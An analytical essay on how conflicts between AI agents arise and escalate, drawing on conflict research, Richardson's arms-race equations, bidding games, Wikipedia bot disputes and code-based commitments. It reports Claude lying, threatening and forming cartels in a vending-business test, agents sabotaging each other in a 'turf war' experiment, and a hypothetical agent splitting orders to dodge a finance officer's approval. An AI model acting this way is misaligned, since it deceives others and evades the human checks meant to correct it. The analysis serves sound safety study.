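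The best-known evidence that disputes over principle differ from disputes over resources comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments run within surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

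The researchers first separated participants who merely opposed a compromise from those who rejected it however much their people would gain. They called the second group moral absolutists and said the issue was a sacred value for them. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers were absolutists about land, 54 per cent of the students about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees about the right of return.

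Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only a painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and another added a concession by the other side on something sacred to it. There were two sets of deals for each group, including these:

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
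| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

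When the deal included a benefit, people who merely opposed the compromise were less angry and less supportive of violence, as a bargaining model would predict, but the absolutists were angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In two of the deals, the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money.

Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions. Among students, such a concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about 48%. If half of them would otherwise have reacted that way, about a third would do so after the concession. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by 75%. The concessions were designed to have no practical value. The settlers' basic deal already ruled out taking in refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return had no further practical effect. The concessions also didn't seem to make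 people more confident that the deal would work.

Participants were reacting to hypothetical deals, and some questions asked them to predict how much their own community would support violence. An offer of money from an enemy may also be insulting for reasons unrelated to sacredness, but that would not explain why it angered only the absolutists, or why their anger also rose when the benefit was peace.

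Fearon's usual remedy for an indivisible issue, a side payment, can therefore backfire when one party regards the issue as sacred. In the bargaining model, a payment adds to the value of a settlement, but these people saw it as turning a painful deal into a bribe. They were more open to a deal when the other side also took a comparable loss, which costs a negotiator no money but may be politically very hard to deliver. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of this research, still predicts that business-like negotiation will fail with the most committed fighters, though it acknowledges that cost-benefit calculations also play a part in conflicts between groups.

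### Is indivisibility a fact or a product of politics?

If some issues are indivisible by nature, negotiators can only work around them. Hassner (2003) took roughly this view of holy places in *To Halve and to Hold*. He argued that they differ from other land because of how believers experience the sacred, and later wrote that rival faiths can coexist only at small folk sites of marginal importance. Hayden (2018), in the lecture *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, objected that Hindus and Muslims in India, and Christians and Muslims in formerly Ottoman lands, have shared sacred places over long periods. But Hayden describes this sharing as competitive in his title, so it may have been a truce between rivals rather than a settlement.

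Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argued that territory comes to look indivisible because of politics. Leaders justify their claims to territory in whatever terms will win them support, and some of these justifications leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. Both sides then enter negotiations with incompatible demands. She argued that this happened in Ulster as politicians competed for support over Irish self-rule, and that it was not inevitable.

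Politicians may be unable to undo a belief they constructed. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, quotes the political scientist Monica Toft, who sees no good reason to expect that a belief's being constructed makes a difference in practice, unless constructed beliefs are easy to change. Sosis thinks they are easier to change for land than for shrines, because a holy land, unlike a walled shrine, is mostly an idea, and believers can keep the idea whole while governments redraw the border. He notes that Israeli governments had called Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, yet Israel handed its administration to the Palestinians in the 1990s and removed the remaining settlers in 2005.

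Sosis, following the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, argues that the religious claims that last longest are the vaguest, because people can adapt the specific rules beneath them without giving up the claim. The same may be true of the goals people give to software. An agent told to keep a system secure can accept many arrangements, but one told to convert every file to Rust can accept only one. If so, precise instructions, which people usually consider good practice, make agents harder to reconcile.

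People who believe that something is indivisible can also disagree about what to do about it. *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution* found that even people who held the belief in its most extreme form preferred different policies. This may help explain why some countries that cannot win by force take their disputes to international arbitration while still claiming the whole territory. They accept a risk of losing everything without conceding that the territory could be divided, which is more or less what Powell recommended.

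Statistical evidence from real conflicts is mixed. Hensel and Mitchell, in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, examined 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. Claims to land that states valued for intangible reasons, such as identity or sacred sites, were significantly more likely to lead to armed disputes and wars. But states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over such land, which the researchers had not expected. Both results may occur because states leave unimportant claims alone and act on important ones, sometimes by fighting and sometimes by negotiating.

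In *Fighting with Faith*, Svensson (2007) studied civil wars between 1989 and 2003 and found that negotiated settlements were significantly less likely when a government or rebel group had made explicit religious claims. Whether the two sides came from different religious traditions made no difference. This supports Goddard, because settlement was tied to the parties' demands rather than their identities. However, leaders may turn to religious language because a war is already going badly or proving hard to end, in which case the claims would be partly an effect of those problems.

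The two studies also looked at different stages of conflict. Hensel and Mitchell included claims that never led to violence, while Svensson studied only armed conflicts. Disputes over principle could therefore often end in early agreement but be unusually hard to settle once fighting starts. If the same holds for AI agents, incompatible goals would be easiest to resolve if they were discovered before either agent had changed the other's work.

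Even the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which Ginges and colleagues studied, had something like a bargaining range. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* measured how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These results describe whole populations, and a deal that most people would welcome can still enrage a minority that is able to wreck it.

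### Why some disputes over values are easier

Two parties that want the same money can only divide it, but parties with different values often care about different places, or different parts of the same place, so each can get what it wants where it cares most. For example, an agent that wants one company's archive in French doesn't conflict with one that wants another company's archive in German.

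When agents' goals overlap, they can trade if they value the issues differently. Suppose agents A and B disagree about two indivisible issues, a program's language and the format of its records. A puts 0.9 of the total value on the language and 0.1 on the format, and B does the reverse. If A decides the language and B decides the format, each gets 0.9. A single coin toss for control of both issues would be worth 0.5 to each agent, and a fight for both would be worth only 0.4 to each after the usual losses from fighting.

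Unlike a lottery, this bargain also leaves both agents with something, and because each holds 0.9, neither gains by going back to fighting. Two issues that can't be divided individually can therefore be settled durably together, as long as the parties rank them differently.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "moral trade" for exchanges made possible by differences in people's moral views. In *Moral Trade* (2015), he imagined a person who cares most about animals and another who cares most about poverty. The first agrees to give to a poverty charity, and in return the second stops eating meat. Each believes the world is better for it, although they still disagree about which problem is worse. People who were about to give equal sums to opposite sides of a political campaign could also agree to send the money to a charity they both respect.

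Ord pointed out that each party to these trades must trust that the other will keep its promise, and that the other would not have done what it promised anyway. The second requirement leaves room for abuse, because an agent has a reason to start doing something others object to if it learns that they will offer it something in return for stopping.

Sacred values limit trade less than they seem to. Ginges and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments in which people were outraged at exchanging a sacred value for a material reward but could sometimes accept exchanging it for another sacred value. In Ord's example, both sides of the exchange serve a moral purpose, so the vegetarian isn't selling a principle for cash. Negotiators who treat all concessions as convertible into money may miss such bargains.

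### Preferences about what others do

Letting each party control its own affairs works badly when each cares most about how the other behaves. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this can lead to a paradox, using the example of a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

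If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the prude leaves it unread and the lewd man reads it. Both would have preferred that the prude read it instead, so respecting each person's private choices produces an outcome that everybody likes less than another available one.

Two AI agents could be in much the same position. Suppose agents A and B each maintain a program. A wants both programs written in Rust, and B wants both written in Go. Each values getting its way in its own program at *a* and getting its way in the other's at 1 − *a*. If they leave each other alone, each gets *a*. A fight for control of both programs is worth 0.4 to each, as before.

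If *a* is 0.7, leaving each other alone is worth 0.7 to each agent, and they have no reason to fight. If *a* is 0.3, it is worth only 0.3, and each would rather fight than tolerate the other's choice. Both would do even better by swapping languages, with A writing its program in Go to please B and B writing in Rust to please A, which would give each 0.7. But either agent could gain another 0.3 by quietly going back to its own language. The swap would therefore need enforcement, while leaving each other alone does not when *a* is above 0.4.

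How hard a dispute over values is to settle depends less on how strongly the parties hold their values than on whether those values cover only their own conduct or also the conduct of others. An agent that absolutely refuses to write deceptive text can still share a system with agents that have no such rule, because the rule restricts only its own behavior. If its rule is that nobody on the system may write deceptive text, it has a dispute with every agent that does. Developers already train models to refuse some requests whatever the user offers, and those refusals need not cause conflict unless an agent thinks they entitle it to police others.

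### Which preferences might AI agents have?

An agent that follows instructions gets most of its goals from them. Its principal can change a goal by sending a message, which wouldn't work on a settler's attachment to land. But training can also give an agent dispositions that nobody wrote down, and these could make its disputes with others harder to settle even when its instructions are harmless.

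Clifton notes that selection for relative performance could also make agents spiteful. When a developer keeps the winner of a contest between two agents, lowering the rival's score by a point helps an agent as much as raising its own by a point. Selection then favours behaviour with *s* = 1, at which the bargaining range is empty. Larger fields are less risky because this pressure is much weaker. If the developer compares each of 11 agents with the average of the others, lowering one rival's score by a point helps an agent only a tenth as much as raising its own by a point, and at *s* = 0.1 the bargaining range is still about 0.16 wide.

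The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, lists several ways evolution may have led people to value harming others. Animals and people may have come to enjoy punishing those who deviate from what they want, or to value harm because it shows a willingness to accept losses in a dispute. Harming those least related to oneself can bring a relative advantage, and groups whose members attack outsiders may outlast other groups. The Center suggests that some AI training could create similar pressures, particularly when agents learn by competing with other learning agents. This is an argument by analogy, and the Center does not measure spite in current models.

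If hostility to outsiders did develop this way, the turf war experiment would not have shown it, because the agents in each run were copies of one model and so about as closely related as agents can be.

Clifton mentions that AI systems could also acquire conflict-prone behavior from human data. People make threats and hold grudges that they would not endorse on reflection, and a system that infers what people want from what they do may copy this behavior. The same could happen with sacred values. A model trained on human writing might treat a side payment as an insult because people do, or it might express outrage but still be willing to take the money. An experiment like that of Ginges and colleagues could distinguish these two cases, but only if the agents had to act on the offer and not just comment on it.

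The most direct evidence about training comes from Vending Bench Arena, where Claude lied, made threats and formed cartels. Ruthless profit-seeking explains this conduct better than spite does. A cartel raises the profits of all its members at the expense of customers, and an agent that cared only about beating its partner would gain nothing from a deal that helped both equally. A ruthless profit-seeker is unpleasant to deal with, but it leaves the bargaining range intact, so others can buy it off.

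This behaviour disappeared after Anthropic changed the training, which is encouraging because it means that a developer noticed a harmful disposition and could remove it. But Anthropic dropped the business training and the training to resist hostile agents at the same time, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in other ways too, so it is unclear which training was responsible for the behaviour.

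Leaving out such training may also have drawbacks. An agent that anybody can bully or trick is of little use in a market, so developers have a reason to make agents tougher. Anderson fears that resistance to exploitation could tie an agent more closely to its current goal and make it less willing to accept correction. In the bargaining model, such an agent would act as though it were owed a fixed share, and two of them could fail to settle even if neither was spiteful. He also does not think developers can solve the problem by adding an AI monitor to penalise bad conduct during training, because if the conduct still earns a high reward, the agent has an incentive to do it more subtly.

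Agents can also fail to agree because they learned different ideas of a good outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes experiments by Stastny and colleagues with small game-playing programs that used LOLA, a learning method that takes account of how the other player is learning. Programs from separate training runs generally cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. They often failed to cooperate in a game in which two friends want to attend a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Attending either concert together counts as cooperation, but each program had learned to insist on a particular one.

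The same programs did better when they played against partners from their own training run. A developer that tests its agents only against each other could conclude that they are good at compromise when they have merely learned the same convention. The researchers partly remedied this by teaching each program several standards for choosing between outcomes and a procedure for agreeing on which standard to use.

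However, agents can fight even without conflict-prone preferences. Opus 4.8 no longer behaved badly in the vending machine business, but its agents still sabotaged one another over conflicting orders in the turf war experiment.

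## How does a dispute climb once it has begun?

A dispute escalates only if something makes the replies harsher over time. This can happen because each side answers the other's hostility with more hostility, because each mistakes the other's precautions for an attack, or because stopping would mean losing everything already put into the dispute. None of these requires spite or an unusual attachment to principle.

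### When each side reacts to the other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races between two nations with a pair of equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In his work *x* and *y* are the two nations' levels of armament. For agents A and B, they can stand for how harsh each agent's measures against the other currently are, and d*x*/d*t* is then the rate at which A's measures are getting harsher. Three terms determine that rate:

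- *ky* is A's reaction to B. The harsher B is, the faster A hardens, and *k* sets how strongly.
- −*ax* is A's restraint, which grows with A's own harshness. Richardson had in mind the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, and *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls *a* and *b* "internal brakes".
- *g* is a grievance that A holds whatever B is doing at the moment. It is negative if A is well disposed towards B.

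The letters *l*, *b* and *h* do the same for B.

Incompatible goals fit most naturally in the grievance terms, *g* and *h*, because they give each agent a reason to act against the other even when the other is doing nothing. Richardson noticed that disarmament does not last if the grievances remain. When *x* and *y* both drop to zero, d*x*/d*t* equals *g* and the build-up starts again. The same applies to two agents that stop fighting while their orders still clash.

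When both sides have a grievance, hostility levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and otherwise grows without limit. Suppose that *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 1 and *k* = *l*, and that both agents start from zero. Their hostility then stays equal, and both equations reduce to d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − 1)*x* + 1. If *k* = 0.5, both agents settle at 2, where restraint cancels reaction and grievance. If *k* = 1.2, each increase provokes more hostility than restraint removes, so hostility keeps growing.

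| Strength of reaction (*k* = *l*) | Level after 5 units of time | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No ceiling |
| 1.2 | 8.6 | 32 | 268 | No ceiling |

A dispute that levels off can still be large. When the reaction is 0.9, the agents settle at five times the level they reach at 0.5. It is also hard to tell early on whether a dispute will level off. After one unit of time, the level is 0.95 when the reaction is 0.9 and 1.11 when it is 1.2, although only the first dispute levels off.

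Because the condition depends on the product of *k* and *l*, one agent that reacts weakly can keep a dispute from escalating without limit, even if the other reacts strongly. If A reacts at 1.2 and B at 0.5, the product is 0.6, and the dispute settles with A at 5.5 and B at 3.75. B still ends up harsher than it would have been against an agent like itself.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university course notes, explains how Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from under £6 million to about £50 million. If the two alliances were alike, plotting the yearly increase against the level of spending should give a straight line, and it very nearly did. The slope implied that reaction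 exceeded restraint by about 0.73 a year. But the line rests on four points, and Richardson already knew that the race had ended in war, so the fit is some evidence that the equations can describe a runaway arms race but very little evidence that they could have predicted one.

### What changes when the parties are software

Nations and AI agents probably differ most in restraint. Nations run short of money and their citizens get tired of sacrifices, but another move takes an agent almost no effort, and it does not get bored. Training an agent to persist until it finishes its task weakens restraint further. The only remaining restraints are any limit the operator has set on time or computing and any reluctance the agent has to cause damage. If the restraint terms *a* and *b* fall from 1 to 0.4, the dispute escalates without limit even with the mild reaction of 0.5.

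The coefficients are rates, so if everything about the agents runs twice as fast, including their restraint, they reach the same ceiling sooner. If the dispute has no ceiling, a supervisor who checks at a fixed hour will find that it has climbed much further. With a reaction of 1.2, the faster pair reaches 268 by the time the slower pair reaches 32. It is worse if only the reaction speeds up. When the restraint comes from people who read the logs once a day, faster agents raise *k* but leave *a* unchanged, so a dispute that would have levelled off may keep climbing.

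Slow replies can also make a dispute escalate. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) found that when both sides act on old information, the balance breaks down once the delay passes a threshold, even if *ab* exceeds *kl*. They put this threshold at a third of an earlier researcher's estimate. In the example with a reaction of 0.5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.05 units of time, where one unit is how long restraint alone would take to cut hostility by nearly two thirds. Past the threshold, the two sides' hostility swings in opposite directions, and the swings grow. An agent may retaliate for an attack that has already stopped and restart the quarrel just as the other is easing off.

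Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible once reaction time passes some threshold, even if both sides want it. That seems too strong, because neither side in the model can notice the delay and wait. Software agents usually reply quickly enough to avoid the problem, but an agent that inspects a shared system once a night might not.

Identical copies lose the benefit of a calm partner, because if one reacts at 1.2, so does the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that systems usually use one large language model (LLM) throughout. Adding more copies is also inexpensive because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to duplicate.

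Extra agents make a runaway more likely, even if each is mild. When three agents each react to both of the others, the pressure on each doubles, so *k* has to be below half of *a* for hostility to level off. With a reaction of 0.5, hostility settles at 2 between two agents but never settles among three. With 11 agents, the limit is a tenth of *a*. This assumes each agent reacts at full strength to every other, which is doubtful in a large group, where an agent may never come across most of the others.

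Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two, *y* − *x*, rather than to the other's level. That version always levels off. With a reaction of 1.2 and the other values as before, both agents settle at 1. He thought this kind of rivalry had some effect but could not be the full explanation, because arms races do happen. This version suggests a useful rule for agents, which is to match the other side and never go beyond it.

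The rule works only if each agent correctly judges how harsh the other is. If both overestimate, hostility can keep growing. With full restraint (*a* = 1), this happens only when the overestimate exceeds 83 per cent. With *a* = 0.1, which may be more realistic for a program that loses little by its moves, it happens above about 8 per cent.

### When defence looks like attack

Richardson suspected that people blame aggressive intentions (*g*) for much of what defensiveness (*k*) causes. In his equations, hostility can escalate even between parties that wish each other well. If *g* = *h* = −1 and both react at 1.2, hostility below 5 dies away, but hostility above 5 grows without limit. A bug that makes one agent delete another's files could push two friendly agents past that threshold, and anyone who arrived later would assume they had been enemies from the start.

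The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this happens in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, a state takes precautions, its neighbour sees a threat and takes precautions of its own, and the first state regards these as proof that it was right to worry. Translated to two agents on a shared machine, the sequence might be:

1. Agent A finds that somebody has changed its files, and restricts who can write to the directory.
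2. Agent B needs that directory for its own task and finds itself locked out.
3. B creates a spare account so that nobody can lock it out again.
4. A discovers an unknown account with broad permissions, which is just what an intruder would create, and deletes it.
5. B concludes that A is trying to stop it from working.

Each agent knows its own motives were innocent and assumes the other knows this too, so the other's reply looks unprovoked. The agents in the turf war experiment made much the same mistake when they mistook conflicting orders for sabotage.

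Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which the other side does want more than it has. Such an opponent treats a concession as a sign of weakness and demands more, so the way to avoid a fight is to stand firm early. People who favour the spiral model usually cite 1914, and those who favour deterrence cite the concessions to Hitler in the 1930s. The models give opposite advice because concessions that would calm a frightened opponent encourage a greedy one. Jervis argued that much of the disagreement between their supporters is about what a particular adversary wants.

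An agent that has just lost access to a directory cannot easily tell whether the other agent is defending itself or trying to take the program. Suppose the program is worth 1 to the first agent, and standing firm would save it but do damage of 0.3. Conciliation loses nothing if the other agent is only defending itself, but loses the program if the other agent is trying to take it. Conciliation is therefore better only if the first agent is more than 70 per cent sure that the other is defensive. If standing firm does damage of only 0.05, the first agent has to be more than 95 per cent sure. The less damage standing firm does, the less suspicion is needed to make it the reasonable choice.

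But this calculation leaves out the effect on the other agent, which is running the same calculation and now has a reason to be suspicious. If standing firm turns a defensive opponent into a hostile one, the true loss is whatever the agent loses in the rest of the dispute, which may be many times 0.05. An agent that looks only one move ahead will miss this. Reid and colleagues list failing to anticipate how others will interpret one's actions among the main ways that groups of agents go wrong.

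Memory could reduce misreadings or make them worse. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions cannot hold a grudge, but it also cannot learn that another agent was harmless, so it may repeat the same false alarm in each session. An agent with memory may keep a brief note that another agent is a saboteur after the evidence for it is gone. Reid and colleagues add that an agent's picture of its peers may be unstable, because the language model processes its memories afresh at each interaction.

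Correcting a misreading removes only the hostility that came from fear. In a dispute over goals, the grievances *g* and *h* remain.

### Paying more to avoid a loss

The economist Martin Shubik described entrapment with a parlour game in *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay and gets nothing.

Suppose bids go up in steps of five cents, and A has bid 95 cents when B bids a dollar. If A stops, it loses 95 cents. If A bids $1.05 and B gives up, A pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses only five cents. So A bids, and now B stands to lose a dollar. Shubik reported that the two bidders together often paid between three and five dollars.

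Each bid can make sense on its own. Raising costs a trailing bidder ten cents more than it has already promised and wins a dollar if the other side gives up, so it is worth trying whenever the chance of that is better than one in ten. The money already spent is gone either way, so the same reasoning applies at five dollars as at 50 cents. Bidders who follow it can reach a total that neither would have agreed to at the start.

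For agents, a bid is the work, time or damage that goes into one more attempt to win. If the bid is a thousandth of the value of winning, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. If each side gives up with that probability at each turn, the contest lasts a thousand turns on average. Entrapment can therefore still occur when each bid is small. The agents' total losses may be modest, but if each attempt also interrupts a service, its customers go through a thousand interruptions.

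Persistence also contributes to escalation. An agent trained to treat every obstacle as something to overcome may overestimate the chance that its rival will give up, particularly if the rival had the same training. It might put that chance at one in ten when it is closer to one in a hundred.

Escalation can be prevented if both sides know each other's budget. The political scientist Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that if two bidders for a dollar each have $2.50, both know it, and both reason backwards from the end, whoever goes first should bid 60 cents and the other should drop out. A bidder that has reached $1.55 can profitably jump to $2.50, because the extra 95 cents wins a dollar, so a rival gains nothing by challenging it. A bidder at 60 cents can jump to $1.55 for the same reason, and a rival that has bid nothing would have to spend more than a dollar to win. People in the auction don't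 usually reason this way. Software might, but only if it could see how much time and computing the other agent had left.

The auction game fits a dispute over goals when only one side can win and the loser, like a losing bidder, cannot recover what it put in. An agent whose discarded work stays in a backup has less reason to keep fighting, because stopping does not destroy the work.

### A hypothetical quarrel between two business agents

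An invented example from Reid and colleagues has two agents working for the same retailer. One manages inventory, and its target is to have products available whenever customers order them. The other manages cash flow and tries to keep as little money as possible tied up in unsold stock. Their quarrel goes through five steps:

1. A product sometimes sells out, so the inventory agent orders enough to keep three months of spare stock.
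2. The cash-flow agent sees money sitting in slow-moving goods and starts delaying the purchase orders.
3. The inventory agent marks all its orders as critical to force them through.
4. The cash-flow agent requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000.
5. The inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

The company loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some goods and has too many of others. Both agents still meet their targets.

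The quarrel is closer to a dispute over goals, even though it involves money. If the retailer had twice as much cash, the cash-flow agent would still want as little of it as possible tied up in stock. Neither agent has misread the other. The inventory agent is right that the other is holding up its orders, so an assurance of good intentions would change nothing, and better information about each other might help them counter each other more effectively.

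The quarrel fits Richardson's account, with restraint close to zero. The company loses the discounts, and neither agent's target includes them, so neither has a reason to ease off as the damage grows. But his equations leave out changes in the kind of move each agent makes. Delaying an order is easy to undo, while marking every order as critical makes the label useless to anyone else who relies on it. The last step, splitting orders to stay under the limit, avoids the financial officer's approval, a human check that could have restrained both agents.

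A made-up case shows only that two reasonable instructions could lead to such a sequence. Reid and colleagues expect these conflicts to be worst when agents interact for a long time and can adapt to each other's strategies, and they think the strategies may never stabilize. A record of real agents over many years would be a better test.

### Ten years of bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots provide the longest such record. Tsvetkova and colleagues examined 13 language editions over the encyclopedia's first ten years, counting how often one bot reverted another's edit, restoring the previous version. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese. Bots also returned each other's reverts more often than people did. Among pairs of English Wikipedia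 bots with any reverts between them, 46 per cent had reverted each other at least once, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs.

These figures partly reflect how much bots edit. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The bots' fights were also slow. A month typically passed between one revert and the next, whereas people often responded within minutes. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the slow pace to bots working through articles in sequence and to Wikipedia's limits on how often bots may edit.

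Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, whose replication found few real fights, also checked how often a revert got a reply. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, they examined reverts between the same two bots on the same article, in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. Of about 562,000 reverts, 93.9 per cent got no reply. Another 4.5 per cent belonged to exchanges in which the other bot replied once, and 1.5 per cent to longer exchanges. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than two months old.

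The two sets of figures are compatible, because one counts by pair of bots and the other by article. Two bots that tidy links across a million articles will eventually each undo something the other did, so they count as a pair that revert each other even if they never clash twice on one page. The count by article is better for studying escalation, because escalation requires one bot to respond to a particular edit by the other.

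Some bots that appeared to be in conflict were running the same code. Xqbot and DarknessBot both repaired redirects, the pages that forward a reader from an old title to the current one. When a human editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States in 2009, Xqbot updated a redirect. Months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the earlier version, so it registered as a revert of Xqbot. Any disagreement was between the human editors, not the bots, and concerned the spacing around a dash in the title.

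Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4 per cent of the reverts between bots on Wikipedia articles were real conflict, and were confident about only 0.5 per cent. They were not neutral, since both had worked for the foundation that runs the site and said the original claims surprised them, but they published their data and code for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict they had observed was over by the time they wrote.

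A few of the fights were real. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that another bot, FrescoBot, was programmed to shorten. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II also made 41 reverts, on a single page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II damaged them again. The two bots made 396 reverts across 15 pages. CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescuing sources throughout, so a bot that relied on stated intentions would have trusted it.

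The second fight ran about 200 times as fast as the first, but neither escalated. In Richardson's terms, the bots' reaction to each other's hostility was zero, because a bot's next move did not depend on how often its opponent had undone its work. Harm can still accumulate in such a dispute in proportion to the number of repetitions, but here each edit largely cancelled the one before. If each exchange is harsher than the last, the same number of moves can do far more damage.

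The record of Wikipedia's bots is only partly reassuring. Incompatible instructions did not produce escalation, even at high speed and over several years, but each bot could make only one kind of move. The record is not evidence about misread intent or entrapment, because the bots had no beliefs about each other and did not track the effort they had already put in. Wikipedia also approved each bot for a specific task, and its administrators could block one that misbehaved. An agent built on a language model remembers, at least within a session, that its last 40 attempts failed, and will probably try something else. If it has administrative access, it may try something much more harmful than another edit.

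The people behind the bots had other options. Mathbot also linked to redirects, and other bots were programmed to replace those links. When Mathbot's developer refused to change this, the argument spread to dozens of editors. They argued first about what the bots should do and then about how they should do it, and the dispute became personal for some editors. They agreed to keep two separate lists after two months and 17,500 words of discussion.

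## Does the ability to make binding commitments prevent conflict or cause it?

When the Wikipedia editors settled their argument over Mathbot's links, each side had to trust the other to respect the agreement. AI agents may not have to rely on trust alone, because an agent can show others the program that will control what it does. Agents that could bind themselves this way would keep many agreements that people break. But they could also bind themselves to demands, and if two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands, they end up fighting even though both would have accepted a compromise.

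### Agreements that people cannot make

Clifton describes two ways in which AGIs might make agreements more reliable than human treaties. They could copy themselves and let the other side examine the copies until it understood their commitments. Or they could jointly build a successor, a new AI system whose goal is to follow the treaty, so it would have no reason to break it.

Binding commitments would help most with settlements that fail only because an agent later gains by breaking them. For example, they would make the loser of a coin toss for an indivisible prize accept the result. They would also make both agents keep to the swap in which each writes its program in the other's favourite language.

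But binding commitments can only enforce a settlement that both agents are willing to make. They do not help when two agents are so spiteful that no settlement appeals to both, or when an agent finds it degrading to decide a matter of principle by coin toss.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how agents could make credible promises by exchanging code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call this an open-source game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the others' source code before it acts. The players are in a program equilibrium if none of them could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

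The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they can't make binding commitments, both defect and get 1.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that a one-sided promise doesn't help. If agent A binds itself to cooperate, agent B gains by defecting, and if A binds itself to defect, B defects too. Agent A needs a commitment that depends on what B does.

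The simplest such commitment is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program.

However, this program would defect against a copy of itself with one renamed variable. A better program would cooperate with any program that cooperates in return, regardless of how its code is written. But A has to run B to find out what B will do, and B has to run A, so neither ever finishes.

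A little randomness fixes this. Suppose the program cooperates automatically one time in 100, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates automatically, and every program further up the chain copies it. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if different people wrote them. A program that always defects averages only 1.04 against this one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more rigorous treatment based on provability logic, the mathematics of what can be proved about proofs, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will.

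Programs of this kind can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. They can do this in a single encounter between strangers, whereas people usually need repeated dealings. But this result covers too many outcomes to predict which one the players will reach, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In a dispute with several acceptable settlements, one agent may submit a program that accepts only a coin toss, and the other a program that accepts only a performance test. The agents then fight, even though each program is sensible on its own.

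### Revealing strength without giving it away

Agents may also fight because each overestimates its chance of winning. If they could prove how strong they were, one might expect all but the weakest to do so. Suppose an agent's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the agent can prove which it is. Others will assume that an agent that offers no proof has the average chance, 0.5, so agents at 0.6 and 0.8 gain by offering proof. Others will then assume that an agent without proof is at 0.2 or 0.4, an average of 0.3, so an agent at 0.4 gains by offering proof too. Only an agent at 0.2 has no reason to, and others can infer its chance from the lack of proof.

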